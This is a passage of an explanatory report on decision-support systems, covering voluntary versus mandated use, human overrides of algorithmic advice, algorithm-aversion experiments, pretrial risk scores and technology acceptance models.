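# Voluntary Use and Override in Decision-Support Systems: Effects on Adoption

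## What counts as a decision-support system, and what makes its use voluntary?

A decision-support system is software that gives a person a forecast, score, warning or recommendation for a decision that the person still makes. Retailers, hospitals, courts and government agencies use such systems. Much of the research on how people respond to them concerns how much freedom the user should keep. An employer can let staff ignore a system, require them to look at it, or require them to do what it recommends. These arrangements may affect how much staff use the system and how good their decisions are.

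Decision-support systems can be simple. A clothing chain's software forecasts that 400 coats will sell next month, but the buyer knows that a rival shop nearby is about to close and orders 450. A physician enters a prescription, sees a warning that the drug interacts with one the patient already takes, and either changes the drug or prescribes it anyway.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes the Public Safety Assessment, a risk-scoring system that dozens of American jurisdictions provide to judges who decide on bail shortly after an arrest. It uses eight facts about the defendant's criminal history, plus age, to produce one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A locally written set of rules converts these results into a recommendation, such as release without cash bail, but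 the judge makes the decision.

In a fully automated decision, the system's output takes effect without a person having to approve it, as when a payment network declines a card. The boundary between automation and decision support is not sharp. A physician who can dismiss a computer warning still controls the decision, but a hard stop, which blocks an action and cannot simply be dismissed, removes part of that control. A judge who signed every recommendation without reading it would formally be using decision support, but the process would be close to automation.

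### Four separate choices

"Voluntary" use of a decision-support system can refer to any of four choices. An organisation chooses whether to install the system. A staff member chooses whether to consult it, and then whether to follow its output in a particular case. The person affected by the decision, such as a patient, defendant or loan applicant, may be able to choose a human decision instead. Any of these parties can have a choice when the others do not.

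Yu and Talwalkar (2025), in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, make the clearest distinction between consulting a tool and following its advice. They define adoption by a decision-maker as the voluntary and consistent use of a tool in that person's work, as distinct from an organisation's decision to buy it. They define reliance as the rate at which people replace their first judgement with the tool's recommendation. This report similarly defines adoption as the choice to consult a system regularly, and reliance as following its advice in a given case. People can rely on a tool only once they have opened it. Laboratory studies usually give the tool to every participant, so they can measure how far people defer to it but not how many would have chosen not to open it.

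In 16 interviews with people from journalism, law, medicine and the public sector, Yu and Talwalkar found several reasons why people don't open a decision-support tool. They grouped these into four categories: the decision-maker's background, beliefs about the model, consequences for the decision-maker, and effects on other people. Interviewees from journalism, law and public agencies described wide use of AI to search and organise large collections of documents. Clinicians also spend much of their time reading patient histories, but the medical interviewees said their colleagues seldom used such tools. They cited unclear benefits, the older risk scores that medicine already trusts, and malpractice liability, which stays with the clinician whatever the software recommends. Poor fit with existing routines also discouraged use. Because liability and extra work can stop people from opening a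 tool even when its answer would have been good, a measure of reliance cannot substitute for a measure of adoption.

Sixteen interviews can show that such reasons exist, but not how common they are. Only two interviewees came from law, and five were mainly researchers. All had experience with AI in their field, so the sample probably overrepresents people who like it. The interviews ended in October 2024, and the tools have improved a great deal since.

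Yu and Talwalkar's definition includes the word "voluntary", which makes it hard to apply when an employer mandates a system, meaning that staff are required to use it, usually under monitoring or threat of penalties. Researchers cannot tell from the usage logs who would have used a mandated system without the rule. Official policy is also an imperfect guide, since staff may feel bound to use an optional system or free to neglect a required one. Survey researchers therefore ask about perceived voluntariness, the degree to which users feel free not to use a system.

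Choice also depends on an available alternative, which is another way to get the task or decision done without the system. Staff can often use their own judgement, and customers or patients may have access to a human service. Affected people often have no alternative. Imai and colleagues drew their data from a randomised trial in Utah in which defendants did not know whether the judge had received a risk score. One of Yu and Talwalkar's legal interviewees complained that a defence attorney cannot question a score the way they can cross-examine an expert who testifies that a client is likely to reoffend.

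### Compulsory to consult, free to override

An override is a decision that departs from the system's advice. A rule can require decision-makers to consult a system but let them override it, as in Kentucky. Courts there had long had access to pretrial risk tools but used them inconsistently. In 2011 the state made the assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions and set a default that defendants with low or moderate scores should go free without posting money. Judges still made the final decision but had to give a reason for departing from the default, according to *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, a Kentucky Law Journal article. The Intercept (2020) reported that nobody oversaw how judges used the scores and that judges faced no penalty for ignoring them.

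Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that full compliance would have raised the release rate among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points. The rate actually rose by four points, from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it had fallen below its pre-reform level. The median judge overruled the default about two times in three. Some judges released more than 70% of these defendants without money bail and others almost none, so judges relied on the same tool to very different degrees under the same rule. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that elections explain part of this, because voters may punish a judge for releasing someone who then commits a crime but may never notice a needless detention. If they are right, Kentucky's judges were formally free to override the default but were under some pressure to do so.

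In the reverse arrangement, people are free to decide whether to consult a system but are bound by it once they do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) created this arrangement in a laboratory in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. Participants estimated how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a mathematics test, with a bonus for accuracy. In one condition, they chose at the outset whether the bonus would depend on their own estimates for all 20 students or on a statistical model's. Those who picked the model still entered their own estimates, but these did not affect the bonus.

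Major League Baseball (MLB, 2025) announced that from the 2026 season a pitcher, catcher or batter could challenge an umpire's call of ball or strike, and a camera system's measurement would then settle it. Challenging is voluntary, and in spring training in 2025 players challenged only 2.6% of called pitches. But nobody can overrule the system after a challenge, so for that pitch it makes the decision rather than supporting it.

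### Right and wrong advice, followed and overridden

Neither adoption nor reliance is good in itself, because advice can be wrong. Over-reliance means following incorrect advice, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people who receive advice from AI. Ten of them used this scheme, in which only the correctness of the advice and of the final decision matters. It gives four outcomes for a yes-or-no decision. The numbers in the table come from an invented example of 100 cases, in which the system is right 80 times.

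| | User follows the advice | User overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right (80 cases)** | Appropriate reliance, right decision: 70 | Under-reliance, detrimental override, wrong decision: 10 |
| **Advice is wrong (20 cases)** | Over-reliance, wrong decision: 12 | Corrective override, right decision: 8 |

The user ends with 70 + 8 = 78 right decisions, two fewer than the system would have reached alone. Eight of the 18 overrides were corrective, meaning that they replaced wrong advice with the right decision. The other ten were detrimental, because they replaced right advice with a wrong decision. The net effect on accuracy is the difference between the two counts, so a manager who looked at only one kind of override would overstate either the benefit or the harm of human review.

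The example also shows how selective a user has to be. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the system is right, *d* the share of right answers that the user overrides, and *c* the share of wrong answers that the user corrects. The user's accuracy is then

*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*c*,

which exceeds *p* only if *c*/*d* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). With a system that is right in 80% of cases, the user must be more than four times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. The user in the table overrides 40% of wrong answers and 12.5% of right ones, a ratio of 3.2, which shows real discernment and still falls short. If the system were right in 95% of cases, the ratio would have to exceed 19. Better systems make useful overriding harder, at least when all errors cost the same. Where a missed disease costs far more than a needless test, a user with 78 right decisions may well do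 less harm than a system with 80.

Whether 78 correct cases is a good result also depends on what it is compared with. A user who would have got 70 right alone gains eight by using the system, even though the user and the software together get fewer right than the software alone.

A further weakness of counting final decisions is that it doesn't distinguish reliance from agreement. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance when a person's first answer already matched the advice. Most of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review therefore ask for an answer both before and after the advice appears, and newer formulas for measuring reliance use the change between the two.

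The Utah trial shows how large the problem can be outside the laboratory. Among cases in which judges saw the risk score, 46.1% ended in cash bail although the recommendation was release. In the control group, where judges never saw the recommendation, the figure was 52.7%. The counts in Imai and colleagues' paper imply that judges' decisions matched the recommendation in roughly 48% of cases with the score and 42% without it, so most of the agreement and most of the disagreement would have occurred anyway. Because the trial randomly assigned which cases came with a score, the gap of about six points is a much better guide to the score's effect than the overall rate of agreement or disagreement.

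Those Utah decisions are also hard to sort into the table's four cells, because doing so requires knowing the right answer. When a judge sets bail for a defendant whom the tool marked for release, no record exists of what that person would have done if released without bail. The right answer eventually becomes known for forecasts of sales or test scores, but often not when a decision changes the outcome it is meant to anticipate.

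### Why organisations want adoption at all

The case for these systems rests largely on many comparisons between statistical prediction and unaided human judgement. The psychologist Paul Meehl collected the early ones in a 1954 book. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, summarises two later meta-analyses. The first, published in 2000, covered 136 predictions. Mechanical rules were clearly more accurate in 46% of them, about level in 48%, and clearly worse in less than 6%. The second, from 2006, covered 48 predictions, of which 52% favoured the statistical method and 10% the clinician. Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, pooled 31 studies with 45,673 risk judgements and also found that risk assessment tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending better than unstructured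 judgement.

Recht argues that this result follows almost by definition from how researchers set up the contest. The person and the formula receive the same recorded data, the possible outcomes are few, and whichever does best on average wins. Under those rules, the best prediction for everyone with the same recorded facts depends only on how often the outcome occurs in that group, and a formula can estimate that frequency from past cases. A person can do better only by knowing something that the record leaves out. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. An observer who knows about the leg should override the formula, and the standard argument for a right to override is that such cases exist. It is still unclear whether people can identify them reliably enough to satisfy the ratio above.

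Algorithms do not always predict better than people. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated an experiment in which laypeople had predicted reoffending as well as an algorithm, and got the same result. On three other datasets the algorithms predicted better, especially when participants were not told after each answer whether they had been right. In medicine, *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that the rules were rarely better than clinicians' judgement in the limited set of studies then available. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, write that people still do most of the forecasting in world politics because data are hard to quantify and comparable past cases are hard to find.

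Almost all of this evidence compares a person working alone with a formula working alone. In decision support, a person works with a formula, and their combined accuracy depends on whether the person opens the system and what they do with its advice. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2007 survey of 149 professional forecasters, many of whom used no algorithm or gave an algorithm's output too little weight. Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" for reluctance to use an algorithm that performs better than the available human judgement. They also study the opposite tendency, automation bias, in which people accept automated advice instead of checking for themselves.

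## Do people accept a system more readily if they can change its output?

In most experiments, people are much more willing to use a forecasting model if they can change its forecasts, even slightly. The evidence is stronger on whether people use a model than on whether their decisions improve. Nearly all of it comes from laypeople who could earn small bonuses.

### Losing faith in a model after seeing it err

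*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies, with about 2,400 participants, on why people reject a formula that forecasts better than they do. In the main task, participants acted as business-school admissions officers and predicted how well real past students had done, using eight facts from their applications. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data.

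The researchers varied what participants saw before they bet any money. One group saw 15 of the model's forecasts next to the true results. A second group made 15 forecasts and learned how far off they were, a third got both kinds of feedback, and a fourth got neither. In the first study, everyone then chose whether a bonus of up to $10 would depend on the model's forecasts for ten new students or on their own.

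Seeing the model perform made people less likely to choose it, although it was the better forecaster. Human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's in the student task and 90–97% more in a second task, ranking American states by their number of departing airline passengers. Among participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. In three of the four studies that compared the groups, even the participants who saw the model do better chose it significantly less often than people who had never seen it perform.

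Seeing human errors lowered confidence much less than seeing the model's errors did. In the first study, confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. People's confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 among those who had seen no forecasts and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own results, a gap that could be due to chance. People who had seen the model perform were about equally confident in it and in the human forecaster, but most of them bet on the human.

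This is a serious obstacle to adoption, since any model that forecasts exam results or sales will make visible errors. Most participants who knew nothing about the model's performance chose it, so the reaction is not a general dislike of algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that laypeople followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This preference was weaker when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, and among people with forecasting expertise.

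### Choosing a model that can be adjusted

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey then tested whether people would accept a model they knew to be imperfect if they could change its forecasts. Their working paper reports four studies. The 2018 journal article reports three and puts a replication with a different forecasting task in its supplement. The study numbers below follow the working paper.

Study 1 used the mathematics-test task described earlier. Participants saw nine facts about each of the 20 students, such as favourite subject and family background. They learned that the model used the same nine facts and was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They received $10 for an hour of experiments, 20 minutes of which went to this study, and could earn a bonus of up to $5. An average error of five percentiles or less earned the full bonus, which fell by $1 for each further five percentiles. A participant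 who matched the model's usual error of 17.5 would have earned a $2 bonus.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four conditions. The first group chose between using their own forecasts and using the model's unchanged. The second group had the same choice but could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and the third could change any 10 of the 20 by any amount. Participants in these three groups who declined the model never saw its forecasts. The fourth group didn't have to choose. They saw all of the model's forecasts and could use them as much or as little as they liked.

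Study 2 repeated the design with the airline task and participants from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Study 3 returned to the students and varied how far people could adjust each forecast.

| Study | Participants | Chose the model when they could not change it | Chose the model when they could make limited changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: students' test results | 288, in a university laboratory | 32% | 76% (each forecast by up to 10 percentiles); 73% (any 10 of 20 forecasts) |
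| 2: states' airline passengers | 1,040, online | 47% | 75% (each forecast by up to 5 ranks); 77% (any 10 of 20 forecasts) |
| 3: students' test results | 816, online | 47% | 71% (up to 10 percentiles); 71% (up to 5); 68% (up to 2) |

The result for the two-percentile limit is the most surprising, because adjustments that small can change a person's average error by two percentiles at most. In Study 3, each step in the bonus was five percentiles wide and worth ten cents, so all 20 adjustments together could raise or lower a person's bonus by ten cents at most. Letting people make these adjustments still raised the share who chose the model by about 21 percentage points. On average, people also adjusted less than they were allowed to. Those who could move a forecast by ten percentiles moved it by 5.00, and those with a limit of two moved it by 1.33.

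Choosing an adjustable model is a weaker commitment than choosing a fixed one, so some of the rise in uptake may not mean that people follow the model more. In their journal article, Dietvorst and colleagues compare how far each group's final forecasts in Study 3 were from the model's, including forecasts by people who had declined the model. With adjustments limited to two or five percentiles, the forecasts were significantly closer to the model's than in the group that could not change them. With a limit of ten, there was no detectable difference. More people had chosen the model, but they then moved away from its forecasts, whereas everyone who chose the fixed model followed it exactly. In this report's terms, the ten-percentile limit raised adoption, at least as a one-off choice, without a measurable rise in reliance.

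Accuracy did not always improve with uptake. In Studies 1 and 3, every group that could make limited changes had smaller errors than the group that could make none. In Study 2, people who could overrule ten forecasts were no more accurate than people who could change nothing, although 30 percentage points more of them chose the model. Those who chose it made large changes to the ten forecasts, averaging 4.17 ranks each, compared with 1.83 ranks per forecast under the five-rank limit. Those who declined it also forecast worse than people who declined the model when they could change nothing, perhaps because people who turned down a model they could partly overrule were more careless forecasters to begin with.

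### Satisfaction and repeated use

People in these three studies chose before they had any experience of the model. Because the 2015 experiments had found that experience with a model made people less willing to use it, Dietvorst and colleagues ran a fourth study with two rounds (Study 3 in the journal article). In the first round, 818 online participants made ten forecasts using a method the researchers assigned. Half had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter could adjust each one by up to ten percentiles, and a quarter could change them freely. Participants then rated the method, learned their average error and earnings, and chose a method for ten more forecasts. They could use the model alone, their own forecasts alone, or the model with adjustments.

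People who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied than those who could not. Those limited to ten-percentile adjustments gave about the same ratings as those with complete freedom. In the second round, more than 80% of every group chose to use the model in some form, and adjusting its forecasts was the most popular option in every group. Of the people who had been free to adjust in the first round, 30% chose to use the model alone, compared with 12% of those who had been required to follow it.

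That last difference suggests that compulsion put people off a method they might otherwise have accepted, but it has another possible cause. Participants who had to use the model unchanged made no forecasts in the first round, so they never learned how inaccurate their own forecasts would have been. According to the journal article, this may have made their own judgement look more attractive.

The working paper also concludes that people forgive errors more readily when they can adjust a model, because only the group that could not adjust the model became less satisfied after learning its results. The journal article leaves this claim out. Participants gave their second rating while looking at two other methods, and the comparison alone could have made a fixed model seem worse. The study therefore supports the view that people like adjustable models and keep using them for a second round,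 but it gives little reason to think that being able to adjust a model makes people more tolerant of its mistakes.

### Replications

Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, repeated the comparison with participants recruited online through Mechanical Turk and Prolific. They call the freedom to change a model's predictions "outcome control" and a say in how the model is built "process control". Their results partly confirmed that outcome control reduces aversion, but they also report problems with reproducibility. In an earlier workshop version, *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), they likewise found that involving users does not always make them rely more on a model. The effect may be less dependable than the table suggests, at least among people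 who do online studies for pay.

The results on process control were mixed. Letting people choose which algorithm to train reduced aversion, but letting them change the model's inputs did not. People who had both outcome and process control were no more willing to use the model than people who had only one.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) found clearer confirmation in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*. They asked 280 people on Prolific to predict how many bicycles a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour, for a bonus of up to £5. Participants knew that average demand was 190 bicycles and that the model missed by about 80. When they could not change the model's predictions, 51.1% chose it, compared with 73.9% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles. This gap of 23 percentage points is close to the one in Study 3, which used a different task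 and a different kind of model.

Bohlen and colleagues also tested whether an explanation could have the same effect as control. Their model adds up separate contributions from six facts, such as temperature and time of day, so a set of simple charts can show exactly how it reaches a prediction. Half the participants saw these charts. Among participants given a choice, 63.9% of those who saw the charts chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study could easily have missed a small benefit. The researchers calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to reliably detect an effect on accuracy as small as the one they observed. Participants who were shown the charts also saw them only once, before they knew they would have to choose, and may have paid them little attention.

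Letting people adjust the model's predictions also improved accuracy. The average error was 128 bicycles among people who could not change the predictions, 110 among those with the 50-bicycle limit, and 100 among those who saw every prediction and could change it freely. The model usually did better than its users, and most of their departures from its predictions increased the error. Still, 68 of the 280 participants beat the model, and 67 of those 68 had access to its predictions.

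### Choosing between an algorithm and another person

In all these experiments, the main alternative to the model was the participant's own judgement. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) instead let participants choose between estimates from a statistical model and estimates from another person. The 292 participants in Zurich, mostly students, had the same task of predicting test results. They knew that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. For each student whose result was being predicted, the researchers had picked human estimates within two percentiles of the model's. In one condition the chosen estimate automatically became the participant's answer, and in the other the participant could change it without limit.

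People chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they could not change its estimates. That share was 7 percentage points higher when they could adjust them. People who could adjust the estimates were also more confident in the predictions they submitted (48 out of 100, compared with 41).

The rise is much smaller than in the earlier experiments, but it isn't a measure of the same effect. Participants who could adjust the algorithm's estimates could also adjust the other person's, so choosing the algorithm gave them no extra freedom. The rise is also less certain than the reported p-value of 0.01 suggests. Each person made four choices, and that p-value is roughly what one gets by treating all 1,168 choices as independent, although a regression with demographic controls gave the same result.

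In this experiment, the freedom to adjust made the predictions slightly worse. The average error was 17.4 percentiles when participants could not intervene and 18.0 when they could. Participants changed 63% of the estimates but did not target the ones with the largest errors. Sele and Chugunova classed the least accurate quarter of the estimates, which were off by at least 26 percentiles, as large errors. Participants adjusted 60% of these and 64% of the rest. When they made an adjustment, they moved estimates with large errors by 9.6 percentiles and the others by 11.3.

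This was probably partly because participants could not tell which estimates were bad. They saw the same nine facts that the model used, and those facts could not show that a student with a weak profile had done brilliantly. That explains why people failed to target the large errors, but not why they left them alone slightly more often than smaller ones. Participants were less inclined to change very high or very low estimates, which may partly explain this difference.

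The same people strongly favoured human oversight. They were asked whether a human should always stay involved when algorithms make important decisions, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). Their average answer was 75, and over 30% answered 100.

### Why would so little control matter?

Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over a forecast, but do not particularly want more of it. The two-percentile result is the best evidence for this, because such small changes can do little to improve accuracy. The finding that people liked a model more after choosing its training algorithm also supports this conclusion, since that choice does not let anyone correct a particular forecast. However, changing the inputs is also a form of control, and it had no such effect. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, describe the use of an algorithm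 as an exchange in which people give up control over a decision for a better outcome. On that view, people who keep even a little control give up less in the exchange.

Another explanation is that people expect to catch the cases a model gets wrong. The 2015 experiments offer some support for this, since participants thought algorithms were better at weighing information consistently but people were better at detecting exceptions and finding "diamonds in the rough". However, an exception usually calls for a large correction, so if this belief drove the choice, people should prefer overruling a few forecasts completely to adjusting all of them slightly. The two arrangements were equally popular in Studies 1 and 2, and a limit of two percentiles, too small to correct a serious error, was almost as popular as a limit of ten.

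The appeal of adjusting forecasts doesn't seem to be specific to algorithms. In a supplementary experiment with 2,014 people, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants a statistical model's forecasts and others the forecasts of an earlier participant. Letting people adjust the forecasts by up to five percentiles raised the share who chose the model's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose the other person's from 21% to 41%. If people wanted to adjust mainly because they see algorithms as rigid, the increase should have been clearly larger for the model.

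Those figures also show that people are reluctant to hand a forecast to anyone else. When they had to choose between their own judgement and a stranger's, with no changes allowed, about four in five kept their own. Participants in the 2015 experiments were also more willing to bet on the model when the alternative was another person's forecasts than when it was their own, although this comparison is between two separate studies. Bohlen and colleagues suggest that adjusting a prediction may give people a sense of ownership of the final decision. Both this and simple overconfidence fit the pattern, and none of these experiments measured ownership directly.

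Some people may have rejected the fixed option in Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's first three studies because of its all-or-nothing wording or the wasted effort it involved. The option was to use "only" the model's estimates, and people who chose it still had to enter 20 forecasts that did not count. The fourth study weakens the wasted-effort explanation, because people who had to follow the model there made no forecasts of their own and were still less satisfied. The wording could still explain part of the original effect. This may not matter much to an organisation that wants staff to use a system, since it can offer adjustable advice without knowing exactly why people like it. The reason would matter for predicting whether the effect lasts once people notice how little their adjustments achieve.

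### Limited adjustment as a way to design a system

These results suggest letting people change each forecast by a small amount. The best test of this design is the second round of the two-round study, because researchers randomly assigned people to be offered either limited or unlimited adjustments. People offered adjustments of up to ten percentiles made smaller errors and earned more than those offered unlimited ones, and they took up the option just as often. Those who used the limited option had an average error of 17.9 percentiles, compared with 18.2 for people who chose the model alone and 20.3 for those who adjusted freely. These averages are weaker evidence than the random comparison because people chose their own method.

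Free adjustment can be a reasonable design. In Study 1, people who saw every model forecast and could adjust it freely ended 8.2 percentiles from the model on average, while people in the fixed condition, who forecast without seeing it, were 18.7 away. Nobody in the free group had an average error above 28 percentiles. In the bicycle experiment, too, the free group did at least as well as the group with a limit. One likely reason is that people in the limited groups could decline the model and then never saw its advice. Where an employer can show everyone the forecast, some of the benefit may come simply from people seeing it before they decide.

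A limit can also cause problems when the user knows something important that the model doesn't. The clothing buyer who knew about the rival shop raised the forecast of 400 coats by 12.5%, but a 10% limit would have capped the order at 440. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite research in supply-chain companies where experts' large adjustments reduced errors but their small ones did not. A size limit there would block the useful adjustments while still allowing those that don't help. Letting people completely overrule a fixed number of forecasts would suit such a company better, even though this did not improve accuracy in the airline study, where participants had no inside knowledge.

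It is unclear how far these findings apply to real work. The largest bonus in the original adjustment experiments was $5, and the online versions paid at most $1. Nobody's health or liberty depended on the forecast, no supervisor reviewed it, and the longest test of continued use was two rounds in one sitting. A physician who may face a malpractice claim might want to adjust the output by far more than two percentiles, or might leave the advice unchanged to avoid blame for changing it. In most of these experiments, participants could also fall back on their own judgement, so the results cannot show whether people would accept a system without that option.

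The participants were also mostly students and online workers with no experience of the task. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey wrote that research with professional forecasters would be especially informative. Experts may well behave differently, because Logg and colleagues found that people with forecasting expertise preferred algorithmic advice less strongly. Professionals also have habits and reputations tied to their own judgement, and many use a system because their employer requires it.

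## Does compulsory use change what makes people accept a system?

Compulsory use seems to change what makes people accept a system. People who can choose whether to use a system mostly decide by how useful and easy to use they find it. When an employer requires the system, pressure from managers and colleagues matters more, and people may keep using a system they dislike. Most of the evidence comes from surveys, and many of the systems surveyed handle records or messages rather than give advice.

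### The technology acceptance model

Researchers usually approach this question through the technology acceptance model, in which acceptance means adoption, not reliance. Fred Davis set out the model in a 1985 doctoral thesis and in journal articles in 1989. Perceived usefulness is how much a person believes a system would improve their work, and perceived ease of use is how little effort they think it would take. Both beliefs shape the person's intention to use the system, which in turn shapes actual use. Ease of use also affects intention indirectly, because people tend to find a system more useful if it is easy to operate.

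The last link in the model, from intention to actual use, depends on people being able to do what they intend. Rawstorne, Jayasuriya and Caputi (2000), in *Issues in Predicting and Explaining Usage Behaviors with the Technology Acceptance Model*, distinguish two ways it can fail. People may want to use a system but lack the training or an available computer, or they may want to avoid it but have to use it anyway. Psychologists had already extended the theory behind the model to cover the first problem, by asking people how much control they have over performing an action. That question doesn't cover the second problem, because the reluctant user lacks control over not performing the action.

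A mandate can also remove the differences in use that beliefs and intentions would otherwise predict. If 100 clerks must log every case in a system and all of them do, they use it equally, even if half of them hate it. In practice, use still varies somewhat, because employers enforce rules unevenly and people differ in how willingly and skilfully they comply. Since almost everyone uses the system in some way, the variation tends to be in how they use it.

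### Nurses and bank staff under a mandate

Rawstorne and colleagues looked for this kind of variation at a hospital that required its nurses to use a new patient-care system. The system helped draw up each patient's care plan from stored information and diagnostic categories. Nurses answered questions about their beliefs and intentions within two weeks of the mandate. Two to four months after the mandate began, they reported whether they were using the care plans in three ways the hospital wanted.

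| Use of the care plans | Variation in intention explained by usefulness and ease of use | Variation in later behaviour explained by intention |
|---|---|---|
| Updating plans as changes occur | 28.9% | None |
| Planning the delivery of care | 29.7% | 12% |
| Teaching students and new graduates | Nearly 24% | 10% |

The 12% is the square of the 0.35 correlation between intention and behaviour, which gives the share of variation in one that the other explains. Nurses who found the system useful were more likely to intend to use it in all three ways. For updating plans, however, their intentions were unrelated to what they later reported doing. Interviews suggested that this was because nurses, once they had started using the system, found it more efficient to leave the updates until the end of a shift.

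The researchers could match both questionnaires for only 61 of the 138 nurses in the study. All of them worked under the mandate, so there was no voluntary group for comparison. The results show a weak link between intentions and behaviour under compulsion, but they do not show that compulsion weakened it, because intentions predict behaviour imperfectly even when people are free to choose.

In *Do I really have to?*, Brown, Massey and colleagues (2002) report a field study of a compulsory system in the banking industry, where the relationships in the standard model did not hold in their usual form. *Modeling Citizen Satisfaction with Mandatory Adoption of an E-Government Technology* (Chan, Thong and colleagues, 2010), which Brown co-wrote, says that users' attitudes towards the system in that study were unrelated to their intentions to use it. It attributes this to employees needing the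 system to do their jobs and having no alternative. Their intentions may have depended more on rewards and punishments than on the system itself, so employees who said they intended to use it may only have been predicting that they would comply.

In the hospital results, by contrast, nurses with a better attitude towards the care plans had clearly stronger intentions to use them. This may be because the hospital questionnaire covered particular ways of using the plans, over which nurses probably kept some discretion. Attitude may still affect the aspects of compulsory use that an employer cannot easily check.

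Brown and colleagues recommend measuring satisfaction instead of intention when a system is compulsory. Chan and colleagues did this by surveying 1,179 Hong Kong citizens before and after the government issued them a compulsory smart identity card. Beliefs like those in acceptance models, such as how useful the card was and how much effort it took, predicted satisfaction with it. Usefulness and ease of use may therefore still affect whether people like a compulsory system, even when they no longer affect whether people use it.

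People can also come to like a system less while they continue to use it. *User adoption of mandatory enterprise technology* surveyed stockbrokers on the Nigerian Stock Exchange twice in four years and found that they had grown more negative about a system they had to use. But compulsion does not always have visible drawbacks. Lou, McClanahan and Holden (1997), in *Mandatory Use of Electronic Mail and User Acceptance*, studied a business college that required its members to use e-mail. Usage, satisfaction and perceived benefits were similar to those in earlier research on such systems, and the researchers concluded that a mandate can be a suitable way to introduce e-mail. E-mail is a favourable case, though, because each person benefits when everyone else has to use it too.

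### Adding social pressure to the model

Davis's original model left out social pressure. In 2000, he and Viswanath Venkatesh added it in *A Theoretical Extension of the Technology Acceptance Model*, which presents the model usually called TAM2. The main form of social pressure in TAM2 is the subjective norm, a person's sense that people who matter to them think they should use the system.

Venkatesh, Davis and two other researchers followed in 2003 with the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology, or UTAUT, which combined eight earlier models. It has four main predictors: how much the system is likely to help with the job, how much effort it will take, social influence, and whether the organisation provides the support and equipment that people need. UTAUT treats voluntariness as a moderator, a condition that changes the strength of another effect. In simplified form, let *S*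 be the social pressure a person feels, and let *M* be 1 if use is compulsory and 0 if it is voluntary. Then

intention = *a* + *bS* + *cM* + *dSM*.

One extra unit of social pressure changes intention to use the system by *b* in a voluntary setting and by *b* + *d* in a compulsory one. If *d* is zero, social pressure has the same effect in both settings.

Vehring, Riemer and Klein (2011) recount in *Don't Pressure Me!* that the 2003 study found a significant effect of social influence where use was compulsory but not where it was voluntary. The study attributed this to compliance, meaning that employees who must use a system respond directly to what others expect, whatever they think of the system. Usefulness and ease of use still mattered, however. Chan and colleagues report that all four of UTAUT's main predictors were significant in compulsory settings.

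The largest pooled test of voluntariness as a moderator supports only part of this account. Chan and colleagues cite this test, a meta-analysis by Wu and Lederer (2009) that combined 71 studies of the original model's four parts: usefulness, ease of use, intention and use. Wu and Lederer classified the studies by how free people in each setting were to choose whether to use the system. Their results differed across the relationships between the four parts.

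| Link in the model | Did voluntariness change its strength? |
|---|---|
| Usefulness to intention | Yes |
| Ease of use to intention | Yes |
| Ease of use to usefulness | No |
| Usefulness to actual use | No |
| Ease of use to actual use | No |

The third result is expected, since a clumsy system is less useful whether or not people have to use it. The last two surprised Wu and Lederer, who suggest that there may have been too few data on use, that other factors may have interfered, or that the original studies measured use badly. The failure to detect a difference is therefore weak evidence that compulsion makes no difference to use. Still, the pooled studies do not confirm the common view that a mandate breaks the link between people's beliefs about a system and how much they use it.

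The two positive results also call for caution. Nobody randomly assigned workplaces to compulsory or voluntary use, and compulsory systems may differ from optional ones in other ways, such as size and complexity. Wu and Lederer also included studies whose researchers had not measured voluntariness, if the description let Wu and Lederer judge it themselves.

### A decision-support system with no visible mandate

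*Testing an Integrated Implementation Model with Data from a Generalized DSS* (Ginzberg, Lucas and Schultz, 1986) studied a decision-support system whose use the researchers first took to be voluntary. Planners at a multinational manufacturer used it to search a very large sales and marketing database. A planner considering replacing a product feature could find out how many customers had it, what else they owned, and how likely they were to want the new version. The researchers sent questionnaires to 597 registered users and received 267 back. The company also gave them a count of each user's queries over the previous six months, so they did not have to rely on self-reported use.

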